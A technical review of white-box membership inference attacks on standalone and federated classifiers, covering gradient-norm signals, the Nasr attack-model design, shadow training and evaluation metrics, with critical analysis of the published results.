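# White-Box Membership Inference Attacks on Standalone and Federated Models

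## Background: membership inference, model access and federated learning

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's file or a photograph, and has some access to the model, which is called the target model. Records in the training data are called members, and records from the same distribution that were not used in training are called non-members.

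Membership inference predates its use against neural networks. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace it to genomics work by Homer and colleagues, who showed that published statistics about a dataset can reveal whether it contains a particular genome. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to classifiers. Their attacker has black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An attacker with white-box access also has the architecture and parameters, and can compute everything that happens inside the model on a given input. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, designed white-box attacks on both finished models and federated learning, in which several parties train one model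 together without pooling their data.

### Why membership can be sensitive

One of the field's standard test datasets comes from hospital discharge files that the Texas Department of State Health Services released for 2006 to 2009. Each record covers an inpatient stay and lists external causes of injury (such as drug misuse), diagnoses (such as schizophrenia), procedures, and general details such as age, race and length of stay. Shokri and colleagues kept the 100 most frequent procedures, which left 67,330 records with 6,170 yes-or-no features each, and trained models to predict a patient's main procedure. Anyone who finds out that a person's record was in that training set learns that the person was a hospital inpatient in Texas in those years.

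Membership in a training set reveals more about a person when the dataset is narrower. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that links cancer patients' morphological data to their reaction to a drug. An attacker who has someone's morphological data cannot tell from it whether that person has cancer. But everyone in the training set has cancer, so an attacker who learns that the person is in it also learns the diagnosis.

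In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) question whether this happens much in practice. They argue that an attacker can learn a hidden attribute of a person with certainty only if the training set covers the whole population, because otherwise the person in the data could be someone else with the same known details. But if the training set covers everyone, membership is not a secret. This argument seems right for an attacker who has a partial description of someone and hopes to fill in the rest. It is weaker in the cancer case, where being in the dataset is itself the sensitive fact, and Jebreel and colleagues list such "confidential contexts" as a separate route to harm.

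Shokri and colleagues count as leakage only what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about others. They exclude inferences that apply equally to both groups, since no useful model could avoid them. For example, a model may have learned that a visible trait is associated with a disease, which lets anyone draw conclusions about a person with that trait, whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

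### The membership game

Researchers define the question precisely as a guessing game between a challenger and an attacker. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the following version.

1. The challenger draws a training set D from some distribution of records and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the challenger picks a record at random from D, and on tails draws a fresh record from the same distribution.
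3. The attacker receives the record with its true label, and access to the model.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

Yeom and colleagues show that when members and non-members come from the same distribution, an attacker who ignores the model is right half the time, so any success above 50% has to come from the model. An experimenter can easily break the same-distribution condition by accident. If the members come from one year's records and the non-members from the next year's, the attacker could tell the two groups apart by date.

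Most attacks compute a score for each record and call the record a member if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Yeom and colleagues call the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate the attacker's advantage. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

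### Loss, gradient and training

A model with parameters W maps an input x to an output f(x; W). For a classifier, this output is a prediction vector with one probability for each class. The loss L(f(x; W), y) measures how badly the output fits the true label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. A model that assigns 99% to the true class has a loss of about 0.01, and one that assigns 10% has a loss of about 2.3.

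The gradient ∂L/∂W has one entry for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, takes a small random batch of training records, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a short step the other way:

W ← W − η × (average of ∂L/∂W over the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training usually takes many epochs. The per-record gradient is the gradient on a single record, which an attacker can compute with white-box access but not with black-box access.

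Training directly lowers the model's loss on members, but it lowers the loss on other records only to the extent that the model learns patterns that generalise. A model that does much better on its training data than on new data is overfitted, and the difference between its training and test accuracy is called the generalisation gap.

### Two early black-box attacks and a baseline

Shokri and colleagues trained a classifier, the attack model, to tell members from non-members by the target model's outputs. The attacker does not know who the target's members are, and so has no labelled examples from the target. Instead, the attacker trains several shadow models that imitate the target, using other data and the same algorithm or commercial service as the target's owner. The attacker queries each shadow model on its own training records and labels the prediction vectors "in", then queries it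 on an equal number of records outside its training set and labels those vectors "out". The attacker trains the attack model on these labelled vectors to take a prediction vector and a true label and return a probability of membership. Finally, the attacker queries the target model on the record of interest and feeds the result to the attack model.

An attacker without suitable data can generate some. Shokri and colleagues started from a random record, changed a few features at a time, and kept the changes that raised the target model's confidence in a chosen class. They warn that this may fail when there are too many possible inputs to search, as with high-resolution images.

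They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Precision, the share of "member" verdicts that were right, had a median across classes of 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default setting, and the attack found nearly all members. On the Texas hospital data, also with a Google-trained model, precision was above 70% for half of the 100 classes and above 85% for more than 20. All these tests used equal numbers of members and non-members.

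The attack of Yeom and colleagues takes far less computation. The attacker queries the target model once, computes the loss on the record, and labels the record a member if the loss is below the average training loss, which developers often publish. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, precision was 69%, against 72–74% for shadow models. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 87%, against more than 99%. The comparison is rough because the two teams attacked different networks. On handwritten digits, where models barely overfit, both attacks were close to random guessing.

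An even simpler rule also follows from the analysis of Yeom and colleagues: call a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. The rule is right about members as often as the model is right on its training data. It is right about non-members as often as the model is wrong on fresh data. With half the records from each group, the share of correct guesses is

(1 + training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

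Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack. It needs no loss, probabilities or shadow models, so any more elaborate attack ought to beat it. It is also surprisingly hard to beat. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model of Bangkok residents' location check-ins that had 100% training accuracy and 66% test accuracy. On that model, the gap attack would be right 67% of the time, and its "member" predictions would have a precision of 60%, the bottom of the 60–80% range that the shadow-model attack reached. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) compares the gap attack with a set of published attacks and reports that it achieves 93% of the best attack's margin over guessing on CIFAR-100, and 75% on the Texas data. An attack's accuracy therefore means little without the generalisation gap of the model under attack.

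A small generalization gap does not prove that a model is safe. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training algorithm that plants secret input-output pairs for each training record. The resulting image classifiers perform about as well on ordinary inputs as unmodified ones, but an accomplice who knows the secret can identify training records almost perfectly. This attack requires a malicious trainer, so it is little evidence of how much ordinary models leak, but it shows that overfitting is not the only possible cause of leakage.

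### Four choices that define an attack

Nasr and colleagues sort attacks by four choices, and a particular attack is a combination of them.

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| What the attacker observes | Black-box: the prediction vector only. White-box: also the architecture, the parameters W, and therefore hidden activations and gradients |
| Target | Standalone: a model that its owner trained in one place, attacked after training. Federated: a model that several parties are still training |
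| Mode | Passive: the attacker only observes training or its result. Active: the attacker alters parameters sent during training |
| Prior knowledge | Supervised: the attacker knows some members and some non-members. Unsupervised: the attacker has records from the right distribution but does not know which are members |

Anyone who downloads a public model has passive white-box access to a standalone target. An active attacker must take part in training, which in practice usually means federated learning. Standalone targets include models that their owners later fine-tune (train further on new data), and the attacker may then have copies from before and after fine-tuning.

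The knowledge row is a reason to read the results with some suspicion, because a supervised attacker already has part of the training set. The attacker uses it to train an attack model that classifies the remaining records as members or non-members. An attacker without this data can use shadow models or an unsupervised attack instead.

White-box access includes black-box access, since someone who holds the parameters can run the model and observe its output. A white-box attacker therefore has at least as much information as a black-box attacker, but how much the parameters help membership inference is contested.

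### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning is the setting where white-box access comes as part of the arrangement. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but too private or too bulky to collect. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds:

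1. The server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current parameters W.
2. Each of them runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data, starting from W, for one or more epochs.
3. Each sends its new parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each participant by its number of records, and the average becomes the W of the next round.

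If three hospitals with 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 records take part, their parameters get weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Nasr and colleagues use a simpler version in their experiments, where all datasets are the same size and every participant uploads after every epoch.

A server that attacks, called a global attacker, receives each participant's parameters separately in every round and can subtract the parameters it sent out. If a participant took one gradient step on all its data, the difference is the average gradient over that data times −η. With more local steps, it is an accumulation of many such gradients. A participant that attacks, called a local attacker, sees only the averaged W at the start of each round. It knows its own contribution but not how the rest divides among the others, so it can at best learn that a record belongs to one of them.

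Participants and the server can also interfere with training. A participant controls what it uploads, and the server controls what it sends to each participant, which need not be the true average. Much of the literature assumes that the server doesn't interfere. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) reports that work on federated language models predominantly assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but inspects whatever passes through it.

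McMahan and colleagues claim privacy benefits for their design, with caveats. They observe that an update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it, and will generally contain much less. This offers little protection against membership inference, because the attacker needs only one bit per record. McMahan and colleagues also note that users must still place some trust in the server, and that in a simple text model the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed. Even so, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, describe privacy as often the main reason for moving from centralised to federated training.

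### Measuring an attack

Nasr and colleagues, like most early authors, report balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses when half the tested records are members. Another common measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 50% on both measures.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that both are the wrong thing to measure. Suppose one attack identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on everyone else, while a second is right about each person with probability 50.05%. The second attack is useless, but it has the same balanced accuracy as the first, which is a serious breach for a few people.

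Real attacks show the same problem. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss threshold against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy and got a balanced accuracy of 60%, which sounds worrying. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be surest of membership, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members. The likely reason is that some images are easy, and a decent model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. (The likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues propose instead, corrects for this by using shadow models to estimate how hard each record is.)

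They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker finds when it may misclassify only, say, one non-member in a thousand. The same loss attack scores 0% by that measure.

False accusations matter so much because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might ask about. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of an epidemic, where the training set consists of patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25% correctly accuses 75 members and wrongly accuses 2,475 non-members. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, but only about 3% of its accusations are right.

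In general, if p is the share of members among the candidates,

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% with p at 10% before they call an attack reliable, and this works out to a true-positive rate 171 times the false-positive rate. With p at 1%, even an attack that found every member would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% or less.

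Some attacks are precise even when members are rare, at least against easy targets. Jayaraman and colleagues tested their own attack on a model trained on shopping data, with ten non-members for every member. At the attack's strictest settings, 97.5% of the records it labelled as members were members. The model was badly overfitted, with 100% training accuracy and 71% test accuracy. For models that generalise well, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the likelihood ratio attack's precision falls substantially from near-perfect once members are rare and the attacker has to set the threshold using shadow models. The right value of p also depends on the attacker. It is low for someone checking a whole city and much closer to 0.5 for someone who already knows that a neighbour spent a month in the hospital that trained the model.

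## Why a training record's gradient differs from an unseen record's

Training directly lowers the loss on members, so after many epochs their loss can't fall much further and their gradients are close to zero. Training doesn't directly reduce the gradients of non-members, so these can stay large. Nasr and colleagues call the result a "distinguishable footprint" on the gradients, and their white-box attack relies on it.

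Their largest image classifier, a DenseNet, has 25.62 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 images. They also think that a gradient vector with so many entries is unlikely to look the same on training records and unseen records, even if the model's predictions do. That would make white-box attacks dangerous even for models that generalise well. This is only a plausibility argument, since a long vector allows differences but doesn't guarantee them.

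### What a minimum requires

Training minimises the average loss over all members. At a minimum of that average, the members' gradients sum to zero, but each one can still be large if the others cancel it.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, predicts w for every record, and is trained with squared error on two records whose true values are 1 and 3. The loss is lowest at w = 2, where the gradients of the two training records are 2 and −2. An unseen record with a true value of 2 has a gradient of 0. An attacker who takes small gradients as a sign of membership would misclassify all three records.

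If one setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every training record at once, each record's gradient is individually zero there. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) calls this condition interpolation, meaning that the model fits every training record perfectly. *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) describes it as usual in models with far more parameters than they need. The footprint argument is therefore strongest for large networks trained until they fit everything. With cross-entropy loss the fit is never quite perfect, because the model never assigns a probability of exactly 100%, but the gradients can get very small.

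Some of the models that Nasr and colleagues attacked are not close to this condition. Their DenseNet classifies all its training images correctly, but their model of the Texas hospital data classifies only 81.6% of its training records correctly.

At an exact minimum of the training loss, the members' gradients sum to zero, so each member's gradient is the opposite of the sum of all the others. An unseen record's gradient need not satisfy this condition, so members can be distinguishable even when their individual gradients are not zero. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) derives an attack that uses a record's alignment with the rest of the training data as well as the size of its gradient, but the attacker has to know all the other members.

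### The last-layer gradient of a classifier

A small gradient also does not imply membership. This is easiest to see in the last layer of a classifier, where the gradient has a simple formula.

Let h be the vector of hidden features that enters the last layer, and let V be that layer's weight matrix, with one row for each class. The layer computes a score for each class, z_i = V_i · h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). If y is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is

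L = −ln p_y = ln Σ exp(z_j) − z_y

The derivative of L with respect to the score z_i is p_i − 1 for the true class and p_i for every other class. A change in the weight V_ik changes z_i at the rate h_k. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to V_ik is therefore (p_i − 1)h_k in the true class's row and p_i h_k in the other rows. Write e_y for the vector with 1 in the true class's place and 0 elsewhere. Then the whole gradient is

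∂L/∂V = (p − e_y)hᵀ

The norm of this matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is

‖∂L/∂V‖ = ‖p − e_y‖ × ‖h‖

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use this formula for a different purpose in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, where they choose which examples people should label next. They want examples with large gradients and point out that examples the model is confident about tend to have small ones.

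For a worked case, take three classes with the true class first, and let ‖h‖ = 5.

| Prediction p | p − e_y | ‖p − e_y‖ | Gradient norm | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.51 | 2.55 | 0.51 |

The model classifies both records correctly, but the second gradient is about 21 times as large as the first. An attacker with a threshold of 1 would call the first record a member and the second a non-member. The formula has no term for membership, so the easy non-members that a loss threshold mistakes for members also have small gradients. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) attribute the high false-positive rates of attacks that threshold a score to such records.

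The opposite error happens with members that the model misclassifies. A misclassified record has a true-class probability of at most one half, so its ‖p − e_y‖ is above 0.5. Nearly a fifth of the hospital model's members are misclassified, and by gradient norm they look like non-members.

### How much of the signal is already in the outputs

Anyone who sees the prediction vector and knows the true label can compute ‖p − e_y‖ without white-box access. The loss alone nearly determines it. If q = 1 − p_y is the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes, then ‖p − e_y‖ lies between q and 1.41q, depending on how q is divided among those classes. When q is small, the loss is also about q. So for a record classified correctly with high confidence, the last-layer gradient norm is roughly 1 to 1.41 times the product of the loss and ‖h‖.

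White-box access also lets the attacker compute ‖h‖, the magnitude of the hidden features. Two records with identical predictions have different gradient norms if their features differ in magnitude. This helps the attacker only if members and non-members with the same predictions tend to differ in ‖h‖, and the footprint argument does not imply that they do.

The full gradient has more detail than its norm, but the number of parameters overstates how much separate information it contains, at least in the last layer. The network that Nasr and colleagues trained on shopping records has 128 features entering the last layer and 100 classes, so that layer has 12,800 weights. All 12,800 gradient entries can be computed from the 128 features, the 100 predicted probabilities and the label.

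The term p − e_y also appears in the gradients of earlier layers. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) writes the gradient over all parameters as a sum over classes, where each class's entry of p − e_y multiplies the gradient of that class's score. These score gradients measure how sensitive the model's scores are to its parameters on this record, and an attacker needs the parameters to compute them. If the score gradients were orthogonal across classes and equal in size everywhere, the norm of the full gradient would be roughly proportional to ‖p − e_y‖.

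Real networks don't satisfy this exactly, but they seem to come fairly close after some training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, compared the full gradient norm with ‖p − e_y‖² on CIFAR-10 training images and found that the two rank the images similarly once training is under way. Before training, when the network's predictions contain almost no information, the gradient norm mostly follows the size of the input.

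*White-box vs Black-box* (2019) derives an optimal attack that needs nothing from the model except its loss. The derivation relies on assumptions about training that Suri and colleagues dispute.

### Measured gradient norms

Nasr and colleagues tracked the last-layer gradient norm while training a classifier on Purchase100. Each record in this dataset lists which of 600 products a customer bought, and the task is to assign the customer to one of 100 groups. The norm fell over the epochs for members but not for non-members, as the footprint argument predicts. The model meets the argument's main condition, with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy.

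They then plotted the gradient norms of members and non-members for an AlexNet, a ResNet and a DenseNet that other people had trained on CIFAR-100 and published. Members had smaller norms. The two groups were easier to tell apart in the DenseNet than in the ResNet, although the generalisation gaps were similar (18 and 16 percentage points), and the attack was also more accurate on the DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the DenseNet's larger size, since the ResNet has only 1.7 million parameters. Another likely reason is that the ResNet misclassifies 11% of its members, which keeps their gradients large.

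The scale of the norms varies a lot between models. The plots run to 3,000 for the AlexNet and to 300 for the other two models. Since ‖p − e_y‖ cannot exceed 1.41, norms in the thousands must come mostly from large hidden features. A threshold that works on one network may therefore be useless on another.

Within the AlexNet, Nasr and colleagues picked three classes in which the average gradient norms of members and non-members differed by 174, 860 and 1,788, and the attack worked better the larger this difference was. The attack also worked better on classes with larger differences in the entropy of the prediction vector, a measure of how unsure the model is. Entropy can be computed from the outputs alone, so the pattern across classes is weak evidence that gradients add anything.

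Nasr and colleagues call the gradient norms of members and non-members "separable distributions" in their conference slides. This seems too strong, because much of the separation comes from records that the model misclassifies. Rezaei and Liu (*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, 2020) examined the same published CIFAR models and split the records by whether the model classified them correctly. The AlexNet's average confidence in the true class was 85% on members and 41% on non-members, but 90% and 85% among correctly classified images.

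Rezaei and Liu also attacked the correctly classified images using seven summary statistics of the gradient, such as its norm and largest entry. The attack was 58% accurate on the AlexNet and 53% on the ResNet, but 70% on the DenseNet, with a false-positive rate of 8%. An attack using the DenseNet's confidence values was 61% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 77%. So in the DenseNet, which fits its training data most closely, gradients separated some records that had similar outputs.

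Watson and colleagues compared the loss and the gradient norm directly as membership scores. The AUC was 0.676 for the loss and 0.678 for the gradient norm on CIFAR-10, and 0.911 and 0.912 on CIFAR-100, which is about what the formula suggests. They then corrected for each record's difficulty by subtracting its average score on shadow models. After this correction, the gradient norm was clearly better than the loss on CIFAR-10 (0.787 against 0.731), so it contains some information that the loss does not. But on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it was worse than the loss (0.511 against 0.557).

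Carlini and colleagues found that gradient norms raised the overall AUC of their own attack and of the loss threshold, but gave no improvement at low false-positive rates. The signal also weakens when the developer trains on randomly altered copies of each image, a common practice called augmentation. In tests by Watson and colleagues, augmentation lowered the uncorrected gradient norm's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.678 to 0.603. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that gradient-norm methods fail under strong augmentation.

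### Which layers leak the most

Nasr and colleagues also attacked the AlexNet one layer at a time. Its five convolutional layers detect local patterns in the image, and one fully connected layer then produces the class scores. The table lists the attack's accuracy when it uses each layer's output and when it uses the gradient of that layer's parameters.

| Layer | Attack on outputs | Attack on gradients |
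| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Fourth to last | not reported | 72.6% |
| Combined | 74.6% (three layers) | 75.15% (four layers) |

The last layer's output is the prediction vector, so 74.6% is the black-box result, and adding two hidden layers did not improve it. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers extract simple features, such as edges, that are much the same for members and non-members. Later layers depend more on the training data, but any membership information they contain is already in the output.

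This may be because of how training works. The loss compares the prediction with the label, so training pushes a member's prediction toward its label. Training changes the hidden features only to improve that prediction, so they have no particular value to approach. A gradient combines the features with the prediction error, which may be why it is slightly more useful than the features alone.

The network computes its output from the second-to-last layer, so that layer contains at least as much information as the output. The drop from 74.6% to 74.1% must therefore mean that the attack model failed to extract all of that information. The last layer's gradient can likewise be computed from the prediction, the label and the second-to-last layer's output, so its half-point advantage over the combined outputs is unlikely to reflect new information, provided that the attack on outputs also received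 the label.

Hidden layers are useful for attacking some models. Rezaei and Liu's attacks on two ImageNet classifiers were 58% and 57% accurate when they used the values just before the softmax, compared with 50% and 51% when they used confidence values.

The differences on the AlexNet are also very small. The test set had 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, so combining four layers' gradients meant five more records were classified correctly. Adding the outputs of all layers to the gradients raised accuracy to 75.18%, or three more records. Nasr and colleagues give the black-box accuracy on this model as 74.6% in one table and 74.2% in another, a discrepancy almost as large as the advantage of gradients over outputs.

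The AlexNet is also badly overfitted. Nasr and colleagues report training and test accuracies of 99% and 44%, at which the gap attack would be right 77.5% of the time, more often than any of the layer attacks. Rezaei and Liu measured a training accuracy of only 92.5% on the same published model, which would lower the gap attack's accuracy to 74.3%. Either way, the gap attack does about as well as the layer attacks, so the AlexNet is a poor model for comparing layers.

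## How the Nasr attack model is built and trained

Nasr and colleagues train a neural network, called the attack model, that takes in the target model's gradient, outputs and loss on a record and returns a single membership score. An attacker who instead thresholds the gradient norm needs a different threshold for each network and uses only the gradient's length.

### One record through the attack

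Nasr and colleagues trained a classifier on Purchase100, a dataset whose records have 600 features each. The classifier has hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 units and an output layer for 100 classes.

1. The attacker runs the record through the classifier (the forward pass) and keeps the output of every layer. The last of these is the prediction vector.
2. The attacker compares the prediction with the true label and computes the loss, which is one number.
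3. The attacker works back from the loss to the derivative for every parameter, layer by layer (the backward pass). The classifier has about 1.3 million weights, so this gives about 1.3 million numbers.
4. Each layer's gradient, each layer's output, the label and the loss go into separate small networks, called components. The label goes in as the vector e_y (1 for the true class, 0 elsewhere).
5. A further network, the encoder, takes the outputs of all the components as one long vector and reduces them to a single score.

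The layer sizes are as follows.

| Part of the attack model | Layers |
| --- | --- |
| Component for a layer's output, the label or the loss | Two fully connected layers, with 128 and 64 units |
| Component for a layer's gradient | A convolutional layer with 1,000 kernels, then two fully connected layers with 128 and 64 units |
| Encoder | Four fully connected layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 1 units |
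| Decoder (unsupervised training only) | Two fully connected layers, with 64 and 4 units |

Every part uses dropout, which sets a random 20% of values to zero during training to reduce overfitting.

If the attacker uses all five layers of the shopping classifier, 12 components each pass 64 numbers to the encoder, for a total of 768. The loss is a single number and the gradient of the first layer has 614,400 entries, but each accounts for 64 of the encoder's inputs.

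Nasr and colleagues keep the layers separate because some contain more membership information than others. They also argue that splitting the task this way reduces the capacity of the attack model, so it can learn from fewer known members.

### Why the kernels have the shape of the layer

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at many positions of its input. In image networks, a kernel usually covers a small square because neighbouring pixels tend to be related. The gradient of a fully connected layer is a matrix with one row for each unit and one column for each input. The entries within a row are related because they are the gradients of all the weights that feed one unit, but neighbouring rows have no special relation because the order of the units is arbitrary.

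Nasr and colleagues therefore make each kernel as wide as the layer's input, so that it covers one full row at a time. (Their appendix gives the width as "Next layer", which could also mean a kernel that covers all the weights leaving one unit.)

The gradient for the shopping classifier's last layer has 100 rows of 128 entries. Each row is the feature vector h multiplied by the prediction error for one class, because the gradient equals (p − e_y)hᵀ. A kernel k with 128 weights therefore returns k · h times that error for each row. The 1,000 kernels compute 1,000 weighted sums of the features, each multiplied by each of the 100 errors, for a total of 100,000 numbers.

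The convolution's output is larger than the 12,800 entries that went in. The next layer of the component has 128 units, so it needs 12.8 million weights to process this output, compared with 1.6 million if it worked on the gradient directly. With 1,000 kernels, the convolution makes the data smaller only when the target's layer has more than 1,000 inputs. For smaller layers, the convolution still helps the attacker because the attack model applies the same kernels to every unit and doesn't have to learn the same pattern 100 times.

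### Attacking several versions at once

An attacker may have two versions of a fine-tuned model, and an attacker in federated learning sees a new version in every round. Nasr and colleagues decided against scoring the record on each version separately and combining the scores, because this might miss how the values change from one version to the next.

Two records might both have a loss of 0.05 in the final version of the model. If one had a loss of about 0.05 from the start, it was probably always easy. If the other began at 3 and fell steeply, the model is more likely to have trained on it. Scoring each version separately would treat the two records alike in the final version.

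The attack model therefore receives the values from all T versions together. The component for the loss gets T losses instead of one, the component for a layer's gradient gets T gradients, and each component's output is T times as large. The encoder then processes all the outputs at once.

The input gets very big. Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, give its size for one record as

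(d + 1 + s) × T + m

where d is the number of parameters, s is the total size of the layer outputs, m is the number of classes, and the 1 is the loss. For the shopping classifier and five versions, this is about 6.6 million numbers. For a ResNet it is over 1.6 million per version, even though Nasr and colleagues used only the gradients of the last four layers and the outputs of the last three. They observed just five epochs of each federated run, and they blame their limited graphics hardware.

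Zari and colleagues also point out that this attack model treats its input as a flat vector, so its design does not reflect the order of the versions. Their own attack uses a network designed for time series.

### Training with known members

In supervised training, the attacker computes the features of the known members and non-members on the target model and trains the attack model h to return 1 for members and 0 for non-members, by minimising

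Σ (h(d) − 1)² over known members + Σ h(d)² over known non-members

A member with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to this sum, and one with a score of 0.3 adds 0.49. Nasr and colleagues train the attack model for 100 epochs on batches of 64 records, half of them members.

Nasr et al. interpret the score as the probability that the record is a member. Training with squared error pushes the score toward that probability, but because half of each batch are members, the score assumes a 50% prior probability of membership. If only one candidate in ten is a member, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 50%.

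The attacker in these experiments knows a great deal. On CIFAR-100, the target model trained on 50,000 images and the attacker knew 25,000 of them, along with 5,000 non-members. On the other two datasets the attacker also knew half of the training set. (The figures for the Texas hospital data contain a mistake: the attack trains on 5,000 members and is tested on 10,000 more, but the target model has only 10,000 members in total.)

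When the attacker knew 10,000 members of the training set instead of 25,000, the attack's accuracy on the AlexNet fell from 75.1% to 73.2%. The attack therefore does not need half of the training set, but 10,000 images are still a fifth of it, and few outsiders have that much of a private dataset.

Some attackers know some of the members, for example because part of the training data may be public. A participant in federated learning could use its own records as examples of members, since they contribute to the averaged model in the same way as other participants' records. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks on federated learning, lists known members as a requirement of both this attack and the one by Zari and colleagues.

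The assumption fits an auditor better than an attacker, as Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*. A model's owner knows every member and wants to know how much the model leaks before releasing it. *ML Privacy Meter* (2020) presents a tool that runs membership inference attacks for this purpose, for example as part of a data protection impact assessment.

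A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, though. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that relying only on trained neural networks as attack models may severely underestimate the risk, and proposes simpler attacks as a benchmark.

Nasr and colleagues trained the attack model for 100 epochs and kept the version with the highest testing accuracy. If they used the same test records for their final results, the reported accuracies are a little too high. With 10,000 test records, chance alone moves an accuracy of 75% by about 0.4 points in either direction, so picking the best of 100 epochs might add up to a point. This matters mainly when two versions of the attack are only half a point apart. Cretu and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate validation records to decide when to stop training.

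### Training on shadow models

An attacker who knows no members can train shadow models and use their members and non-members as examples for the attack model. White-box access makes this easier because the attacker knows the target's exact architecture. The attacker still needs data similar to the target's, though Shokri and colleagues found that noisy data can be enough for black-box attacks. The attacker also needs a rough idea of training settings such as the learning rate and number of epochs, which the parameters alone do not reveal.

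A white-box attack trained on shadow models works less well on the target, because separately trained networks put similar features in different positions. Cretu and colleagues measured this drop on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, using an attack model similar to the Nasr model. An attack on the outputs of the second-to-last layer had an AUC of 0.805 when trained on known members of the target, but 0.509 when trained on shadow models, which is no better than guessing. For the last layer's gradient, the AUC fell only from 0.837 to 0.789. They think gradients transfer better because members and non-members differ in gradient norm, which does not depend on the order of the units.

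They then combined outputs and gradients with a third set of last-layer features:

| Target model | AUC with known members | AUC with shadow models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.860 | 0.837 |
| Texas hospital data | 0.912 | 0.857 |
| Purchase100 | 0.757 | 0.745 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.690 | 0.687 |

An attacker without known members does nearly as well as an auditor, except on the hospital data. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *ML-Doctor*. They attacked 20 image classifiers with a simplified version of the attack that uses only the last layer's gradient, and found that giving the attacker 70% of the training set instead of shadow data helped only a little. The loss was the strongest signal among the attack model's inputs.

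Researchers still use both versions. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes both the attack with known members and the attack with a shadow model among its standard methods.

### Training without labels

In the unsupervised version, the attacker has a pool of members and non-members without labels, so the attack model can't learn to predict membership directly. The attacker instead adds a decoder, a small network trained to reconstruct five facts about each record from the encoder's single score: the loss, whether the target model classified the record correctly, its confidence in the true class, the entropy of its prediction, and the gradient norm. The encoder and decoder train together, so the encoder learns to capture as much information about these five as it can in the score. After training, the attacker discards the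 decoder.

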